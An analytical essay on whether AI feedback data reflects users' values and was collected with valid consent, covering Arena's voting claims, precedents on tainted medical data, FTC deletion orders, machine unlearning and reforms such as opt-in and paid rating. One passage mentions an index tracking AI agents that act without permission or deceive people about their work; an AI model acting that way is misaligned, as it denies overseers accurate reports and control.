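In June 2026 Angelopoulos, the chief executive of Arena (formerly LMArena), told visitors in *$100M in eight months* that by voting they were "guiding AI towards your values". He also compared the site to a democracy, "because voting is the mechanism that allows us to represent people". By then Arena had collected more than 82 million votes and had over 10 million visitors a month.

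Arena's voters know that they are judging models, which makes them better informed than most people who give feedback. Arena's *How It Works* tells them that votes shape public rankings and that developers receive some of their feedback, so a vote can influence how companies build AI. In July 2026, according to Arena's *Product Changelog*, the company also began ranking models with reward models that it had trained on millions of votes.

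But Arena asks visitors to decide "which answer best fits your needs", not what AI should value. That is a sensible way to choose a chatbot, but a strange way to vote on values. Someone who wants help writing a fake review may find that the most obliging model fits her needs best. The Alignment Index that Arena added in October 2026 comes closer to questions of values, because it tracks whether AI agents act without permission or deceive people about their work. However, it measures the agents' conduct rather than what the voters think is right.

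Arena's comparison with democracy also fails because of who votes and how often. Arena's *FAQ* invites people to vote as often as they like and says that "the more you vote, the more reliable and representative the leaderboard becomes". More votes can make a ranking more precise, but they make it more representative only if they come from people who were missing before. If 990 visitors vote once each and ten enthusiasts vote a hundred times each, the enthusiasts are 1% of the voters but cast just over half of the votes.

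Arena describes its community as diverse, with students, researchers and everyday users, but the programmer and blogger Simon Willison calls the voters "model enthusiasts" in *Understanding the recent criticism of the Chatbot Arena* (2025). Both could be accurate, since a site can attract many kinds of people and still get most of its votes from a few of them.

Around mid-2025, LMArena wrote that its votes came from "intrinsic motivation" because there was "no payment or external incentive". This is hard to reconcile with an earlier paper in which its founders said that the free service gave people an incentive to take part. But free access doesn't depend on voting for a particular model, so it is closer to paying an assembly member than to buying a vote. The incentive does little to weaken Arena's claim about values. The bigger problems are that nobody chose the voters to represent anyone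 and that they are answering a different question.

Arena's data does support the narrower claim that visitors to the site preferred one model's answers to another's on the prompts they typed. Developers find this information useful enough to pay for, and the claim doesn't depend on a comparison with democracy.

### One result and three claims

Suppose a company has 700 million users, about a tenth of the world's adults. A fifth of them, 140 million people, have each chosen once between a friendly letter and a firm one, and 62% picked the friendly letter. The company could say "users preferred this", "this reflects our users' values" or "this reflects humanity's values".

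The first statement is true of the people who chose, even if some had shared their chats under pressure or picked the friendly letter because they were tired. The company should say which users it means, because a reader could easily take "users" to mean all users.

To see how little the company knows about everyone else, let *s* be the share of a population that made the choice and *p* the share of those people who picked the friendly letter. If nothing is known about the rest, support across the whole population could be anywhere in the range

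$$s\,p \;\le\; \text{support} \;\le\; s\,p + (1 - s)$$

The lower figure would be correct if everyone who didn't choose had picked the firm letter, and the upper one if they had all picked the friendly letter.

| Whose preference | Share who chose | Possible support for the friendly letter |
|---|---|---|
| People who made the choice | 100% | 62% |
| All the company's users | 20% | 12% to 92% |
| All adults in the world | 2% | 1% to 99% |
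| All users, from a random survey with a 70% response rate | 70% | 43% to 73% |

The extremes are unlikely, and a company could narrow the range with reasonable assumptions about the missing people, but it would be relying on those assumptions rather than on its 140 million clicks. If it invited 2,000 users at random and 62% of the 1,400 who replied picked the friendly letter, it would know more about its users as a whole, even with a sampling error of a few percentage points.

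Even a good survey wouldn't show that the friendly letter reflects users' values, since people don't always pick what they care about most. The company would also have to ask users for their reasons, check whether the letters worked, and find out whether dependent users chose differently when they had better options. If most users still favoured the friendly letter after seeing its results, the company could reasonably say that it was what most of them wanted from a letter. Other users would still have different priorities, so any claim about "our users' values" would have to be limited at least to most users.

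To claim that its model follows "humanity's values", the company would have to do the same work with people who have never used its product, in languages it may not support well. Even a perfect worldwide survey would only be evidence of what people prefer. It could show that most adults like friendly letters, but not that they had agreed to have the chatbot write one for a tenant whose landlord ignores polite requests.

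## What to do when consent was defective

A company that has exaggerated what its data shows can reword the claim, but the problem is harder to fix if it shouldn't have collected the data at all. Suppose a chatbot company trains a reward model on two million ratings, then learns that some schools forced pupils to share their chats and provide those ratings. It could keep everything, delete the ratings but keep the model, or delete both. Medical researchers have argued for decades over a similar choice in far worse cases.

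### Results from unethical research

Nazi scientists studied treatments for hypothermia by immersing concentration camp prisoners in icy water until they died. Ethicists still disagree about whether anyone may use the results, and Farahani and Janhonen (2024) set out both sides in *Indignity of Nazi data*. The main argument for using the results is that nobody can undo the harm, and ignoring a finding that could save lives would only add another loss. *The ‘Ethical’ COVID-19 Vaccine is the One that Preserves Lives* goes further, arguing that scientists are morally required to build on unethical past research if the benefits are valuable enough.

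There are four kinds of objection. The results may be wrong, because critics have found many of the studies unscientific and nobody can ethically repeat them to check. A scientist who knowingly builds on the results may become complicit in the experiments. Using them may teach future researchers that good results excuse bad methods. The victims never agreed to serve science, so using the data may wrong them again.

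Someone can accept one of these objections and reject the others. Robert Pozos at first used the Nazi data and argued for doing so, but by 1987 he had begun to question this. In 1992 he concluded that scientists should have access to the data but shouldn't cite it. Farahani and Janhonen would allow its use only for important work, such as research on life-threatening diseases, and only if the work was likely to add a minimum number of healthy years to people's lives. An international board including victims' representatives would have to approve each project.

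Medical journals face a more recent version of the problem. A 2019 review examined 445 studies of organ transplants in mainland China, where hospitals had used organs from executed prisoners. It found that 439 didn't report that donors had consented, although 324 reported approval from an ethics committee. The reviewers called for journals to retract more than 400 papers. Six years later, journals were still working through them, according to Retraction Watch's *Suspect Organ Transplant Papers Remain in the Literature*, and at least 17 papers still carried provisional warnings from 2019 and 2020.

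The retractions show that doubts about ethics and doubts about accuracy can arise independently. In July 2026 the journal *Transplant International* withdrew a 2015 paper on emergency liver transplants at a hospital in Guangzhou. The editors acted because the authors wouldn't say where the organs had come from, and the notice, *Retraction* (2026), doesn't dispute the paper's results. The editors had good reason to ask. *Retraction* (2019), a *PLOS ONE* notice, reports that researchers behind a different paper told that journal that most organs at the same hospital's transplant centre between 2004 and 2008 came from executed prisoners. In another case, *RETRACTION* describes both unverified donors and duplicated graphs, which would have been a problem even if every donor had consented.

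### What carries over to chats

Nothing in a chatbot's terms of service compares with these cases, but the four objections still help determine what the company should do about the pupils' ratings.

Accuracy is the easiest problem to deal with, because the company can collect similar ratings again. It could pay a few thousand willing people, including pupils whose parents agree, to compare similar answers. If the new ratings differed from the old ones, the old ones were probably misleading, and if they matched, the company wouldn't need the old ones. This also weakens the best argument for keeping tainted data, which is that it can't be obtained ethically. That argument may apply to the hypothermia results, but keeping the pupils' ratings mostly saves the company money.

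Complicity depends on how far removed someone is from the wrong. *Religious Concerns About COVID-19 Vaccines* describes how societies have managed complicity by separating the original act from later, beneficial uses. The Vatican, for example, considered people who took a COVID-19 vaccine far enough removed from the abortions behind some cell lines. An AI company that collects data, trains on it and sells the result is not removed in this way. In the school example, the teachers applied the pressure, so the company has some excuse until it finds out. The immigrant who asks the chatbot about her doctor's letters is more like the vaccinated patient, and has done nothing wrong by using it.

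The objection about future wrongdoing applies most strongly to AI, because the same company will soon train another model and will know whether it benefited from its last shortcut.

The wrong here is much smaller than in medicine, so respect for the people wronged matters less, but it is also much easier to show. Farahani and Janhonen discuss the philosopher Carol Quinn's view that dignity depends on control, and that victims or their families should therefore control what happens to the data. Relatives have to speak for people the Nazis murdered, but the pupils are alive, and the company can probably reach them or their parents through the schools. It could explain what happened and keep only the ratings it gets permission to use.

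To do that, the company needs to know which ratings came from those schools and what terms applied at the time. *Transplant International* hadn't proved that the organs came from prisoners, but it put the burden on the authors, who couldn't or wouldn't show otherwise. Applying that standard to every chat would be excessive, but it seems fair where a company has reason to suspect that someone pressured a whole group.

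### Orders to destroy models

US regulators have sometimes made companies give up what they built with improperly obtained data. The law firm Mintz (2024) traces this remedy to a settlement over data illegally collected from Facebook users. The settlement required the deletion of any algorithms derived even partly from that data.

The case closest to a subsidised chatbot is the Federal Trade Commission's 2021 settlement with Everalbum, maker of the photo storage app Ever. According to the FTC, the company switched on facial recognition for everyone by default, and until April 2019 most users couldn't turn it off. It also combined millions of faces from users' photos with public datasets to develop technology that it sold to businesses. One commissioner, quoted by JD Supra, accused it of "baiting consumers into using Ever, a 'free' app". The settlement required Everalbum to delete the photos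 of people who had deactivated their accounts, along with any facial recognition models it had developed with users' photos, and a year later the company reported that it had done so.

The FTC had earlier fined Google $170 million over children's data and Facebook $5 billion for deceiving users, but let both keep what they had built, as JOLT Digest notes. In 2022 it ordered WW, formerly Weight Watchers, to delete algorithms because its app for children as young as eight had allegedly collected their data without parental consent, according to Akin Gump's *FTC Orders Company to Delete Algorithms* (2022).

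These orders don't show that default training is illegal. Everalbum allegedly told users it wouldn't apply facial recognition unless they chose it, and promised to delete photos it kept. A chatbot company might have done something equivalent if it trained on the chats of users who had opted out, but not if it described its training setting accurately and respected people's choices.

*Position* (2026), a paper on data that companies take without permission, explains why deleting the data alone is a weak deterrent. If a company can keep a model's abilities after a manageable penalty, taking data improperly may be cheaper than paying for it. To use invented figures, suppose proper consent and payment would cost $10 million. A company that skips them has a 10% chance of getting caught and paying a $20 million fine, so the expected cost is $2 million. If getting caught also meant losing a model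 worth $200 million, the expected cost would rise to $22 million, and the company would be better off getting consent and paying.

But the remedy seems to be going out of favour. Hughes and Whitford (2026), in *US FTC could be headed away from data-deletion remedies*, report that FTC commissioner Mark Meador said in March that people view deleting data and algorithms as "the more extreme measures". The FTC has also set aside its 2024 order against the AI company Rytr. Hogan Lovells' *In rare move, FTC sets aside Rytr Order for burdening AI innovation* interprets this as a shift in how the agency will enforce the law on AI.

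A case from the same month as Meador's remark ended in a weaker settlement. In 2014, the dating site OkCupid had given the AI company Clarifai about 3 million users' photos, in breach of its own privacy policy. Reuters' *AI company deleted OKCupid user photos, data after FTC scrutiny* (2026) reports that OkCupid settled by agreeing not to misrepresent its policies, and that the FTC had no power to fine it for the alleged violations. Clarifai, which the FTC didn't accuse of anything, said in April that it had deleted the photos and every model trained on them. It didn't say how many models there were or how long it had used them, and after 12 years they may have had little value left.

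If a regulator ordered a company to delete every model trained even partly on the pupils' ratings, including its current chatbot, millions of people would lose a tool they use, and dependent users would suffer most. A narrower order would probably make more sense. The company could go back to the language model it had before training on feedback, delete the reward model and repeat that training without the pupils' ratings. It would lose what the ratings had contributed, but users would keep a working chatbot while the replacement was trained. The order would also have to cover newer models that had learned from the old chatbot's answers. Otherwise the company could pass the benefit on to them before deleting anything.

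### Removing one person from a model

A user might want a company to remove her data without destroying the model. *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (Bogen, Cooper and colleagues, 2024) explains why this is difficult. Training uses examples to adjust a huge set of numbers, and nobody can pick out the part that came from one conversation. The reliable method is to remove the conversation from the training data and train a new model from scratch, which is often too expensive for large models. A company could save money by retraining once for many requests, but people would then have to wait for the next round.

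Machine unlearning tries to get a result similar to retraining with less computation. One common method, gradient ascent, reverses ordinary training by adjusting the model to do worse on the examples it should forget. *On the Impossibility of Retrain Equivalence in Machine Unlearning* (Yu, He and colleagues, 2025) shows that methods like this, which use only the data to be forgotten, can't generally guarantee the same result as retraining, because developers train models in stages and the order of the stages affects the outcome.

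A model with one adjustable number θ gives the basic idea. It sees an input *x*, predicts *xθ* and should have predicted *y*, so its squared error is (*xθ* − *y*)². Each unlearning step of size η increases the error:

$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t + 2\eta x(x\theta_t - y)$$

Now take two models that learned from the same data in a different order and ended up with slightly different values of θ. If Δ is the gap between them, subtracting one update from the other gives

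$$\Delta_{t+1} = (1 + 2\eta x^2)\,\Delta_t$$

If 2ηx² is 0.1, the gap grows by 10% each step and is about 6.7 times its original size after 20 steps. So the two models can't both be approaching the single model that retraining would have produced. Yu and colleagues prove a general version of this result for linear models with many parameters.

Yu and colleagues found that language models were usually slowest to unlearn the data they had learned most recently. They trained versions of Llama and Qwen on the same four datasets in different orders, then made each version unlearn a dataset that had taught it to refuse unsafe requests. With gradient ascent on an 8-billion-parameter Llama, the log probability of refusing fell by 14.9 if the model had learned the safety data first, but by only 2.9 if it had learned it last. Developers generally use preference data late in training, so it may be especially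 hard to unlearn, though the study tested refusals and not user ratings. The result also doesn't cover methods that use the remaining data or that prepare for deletion before training begins.

*Explainable reinforcement learning from human feedback to improve alignment* (2025) proposes a method designed for feedback that first reverses the effect of selected comparisons on the reward model and then fine-tunes the chatbot further. This takes less work than repeating the whole process, but the method is meant to improve a model's answers, and a model that answers better may still carry traces of the comparisons.

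*Protecting the Undeleted in Machine Unlearning* (2026) warns that deleting one person's data, even perfectly, can compromise the privacy of others. Suppose a charity publishes the average rent arrears of two tenants, £400. If one of them withdraws, the average changes to £700, which is exactly what the other tenant owes. A model trained on data from millions of people is unlikely to expose anyone so easily, but the same principle applies.

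In *Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models*, Xu, Du and colleagues (2026) reviewed research up to late August and concluded that testing a model isn't enough to show that information is gone from the whole system around it. A chatbot may keep the same details in its memory of the user, in search indexes or in temporary files, and a later update can bring them back.

How much this matters depends on what the person wants removed. The tenant's choice between two letters changed a reward model very slightly, and nobody would notice if that change remained. Her account of her debts is more sensitive, and revealing the new address of a woman hiding from a violent ex-partner could get her killed. A company should quickly delete stored chats containing such details and block the model from repeating them, without claiming that either step removes every trace. If it collected two million ratings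 from users under pressure, their combined effect could be large enough to justify retraining the reward model.

### Changing how companies collect feedback

Because removal is so difficult, it is better to get consent right before training. Each of the main proposals addresses some defects in consent but not others.

| Change | Mainly repairs | Leaves | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access that doesn't depend on sharing | Pressure to agree | Settings people never notice, and no pay | Less data |
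| Opt-in | Agreement by default | Pressure, if refusing is costly | A smaller and perhaps odder sample |
| Fresh consent when terms change | Broken promises | Models already trained on old chats | Repeated requests that people stop reading |
| Separate payment for feedback | Underpayment | Risks people don't understand | Careless raters |
| Independent review | Serious risks that users can't see | People who agree reluctantly | Delay and expense |
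| Bargaining as a group | Low pay and one-sided terms | People outside the group | A majority may trade away what a minority needs |

None of these repairs a preference that the product itself has changed, such as the translator's new taste for smooth drafts.

Opt-in works only if people understand the request. The model bill by Winters and colleagues would require a separate, plain-language notice in every language in which the company offers its chatbot. That would be a big improvement for the immigrant if she can chat in Tigrinya but has to read the settings in English. Under the bill, silence or continued use also wouldn't count as agreement. People who ignore a notice of new terms would stay on the old ones, and the company would have to keep their chats separate from those of people who agreed. This would protect the translator from the quiet, retroactive changes that FTC staff have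 warned about.

Another part of the bill could reduce dependence itself by giving users the right to download their chats in a format that other software can read. The translator could then take her year of threads to a rival product, so a threat to cut off her access would put less pressure on her. She would still have to learn how the new product works, and the right would not help a pupil whose school has chosen the chatbot.

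Payment fits less easily with the bill, which bans charging people more for refusing to share. A $5 discount for people who share is hard to tell apart from a $5 surcharge for people who don't. Paying cash for a separate rating task avoids this problem, but it makes the task a job. Peter and Devlin point out that annotators sometimes work unpaid overtime to meet strict quality requirements and unrealistic workloads. A fair rate should cover all the time people spend, including time on work that the company rejects.

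Paid raters may also click through as fast as they can. If a share *c* of them choose at random, and a share *p* of the careful ones prefer the friendly letter, the recorded share is

$$(1-c)\,p + \frac{c}{2}$$

If 20% of raters clicked at random and the true figure were 70%, the company would record 66%, and the reward model's gap between the letters would shrink from 0.85 to 0.66. Random clicking weakens a majority but doesn't reverse it. Raters who always pick the first answer would do more damage unless the company shuffled the order.

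Independent review could catch problems that individual users would miss. In 2013 the law professor Ryan Calo proposed consumer subject review boards, small committees inside companies that would review plans to study customers much as university ethics committees review research. A board might have asked why a company needed pupils' chats at all. If it ruled out serious risks, it would also provide part of the safeguard that Emanuel's defence of generous incentives relies on. But a committee whose members work for the company may find it hard to refuse a profitable project. Outside committees may also miss defective consent, since most of the transplant studies reported ethics approval but hardly any reported donors' consent. Farahani and Janhonen's idea of giving victims' representatives a place on the board is worth copying, with seats for free users and parents.

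Bargaining as a group has the opposite weakness. A union of users would be independent of the company and could win better terms than any user could alone, perhaps including a say over what happens to wrongly collected data. But most members might happily accept data sharing by default in return for a higher message limit, so the woman hiding from her ex-partner would need the right to refuse whatever the union agreed to.

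### A paid study and a free plan

*ThoughtTrace* (Jin, Li and colleagues, 2026) is a public dataset of feedback that researchers recruited and paid people to give. The researchers hired 1,058 people through Prolific, a website for recruiting paid study participants. After a tutorial and a short quiz, participants did two tasks of their own choosing with a chatbot, for up to ten minutes each. As they went, they wrote down why they had sent each message and what they thought of each answer. The chatbot couldn't see these notes.

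| | ChatGPT's free plan | ThoughtTrace |
|---|---|---|
| How people take part | Sharing is on unless they switch it off | They sign up for the study |
| Payment for sharing | None | More than the minimum wage |
| What refusing costs | Nothing | The fee for about 20 minutes |
| Outside ethics review | Not normally | Yes |
| Mention of model training | In the text under the setting | None in the printed consent text |
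| What the data contains | Whatever people use the chatbot for | Short tasks, with people's reasons |

The notes contained information missing from ordinary feedback. In one example, a nervous traveller asks for help preparing for a conference abroad and gets a standard checklist. In her notes, she complains that it is generic and ignores the conference. Her next message only asks for a more structured breakdown, so a company looking only at the chat might never know she was disappointed.

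ThoughtTrace is better than the free plan on pay, review and active agreement, but its consent form, surprisingly, doesn't mention that the conversations would go into a public dataset or help to train models. The form covers age, the right to stop and anonymity, and describes the study only as one that would "investigate how people interact with AI chatbots". Jin and colleagues used the notes to train a model and released the data under a licence that allows commercial use, though they ask people not to use it for manipulation or surveillance. Participants may have learned more on Prolific, and many wouldn't have minded. Still, free-plan users, even with the much-criticised switch, are told more on this point than participants were told in the study's printed form.

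The study also had a narrow sample of fluent English speakers, who tended to be under 35, have degrees and use AI often. Jin and colleagues admit that asking people to record their thoughts may change those thoughts, for example by making their preferences more extreme because strong views are easier to write down. The platform rejected a few people who finished suspiciously fast. No one had to depend on the chatbot, so the study couldn't show how someone like the immigrant rates a tool she can't replace.

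An opt-in version of the free plan would still collect data from people's real tasks, but its sample could be skewed too. In the earlier chatbot example, there are 1,000 paying and 1,000 subsidised users, and 55% of all users prefer the short, friendly style. If 10% of paying users and 5% of subsidised users opted in, the company would have 150 people, and 60% of them would prefer that style. A large company would still have plenty of data, but it would need to work out how the people who opted in differed from everyone else. A small paid sample drawn from both groups could help it do so.

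Ending subsidised access would be the most drastic way to avoid tainted data, but it would shut out people like the immigrant. Training only on paying users' chats would let her keep the chatbot but still leave her preferences out of the model. A better option would be to keep the free plan, leave sharing off and pay some free users for a separate task, with the data's purpose stated on a form.
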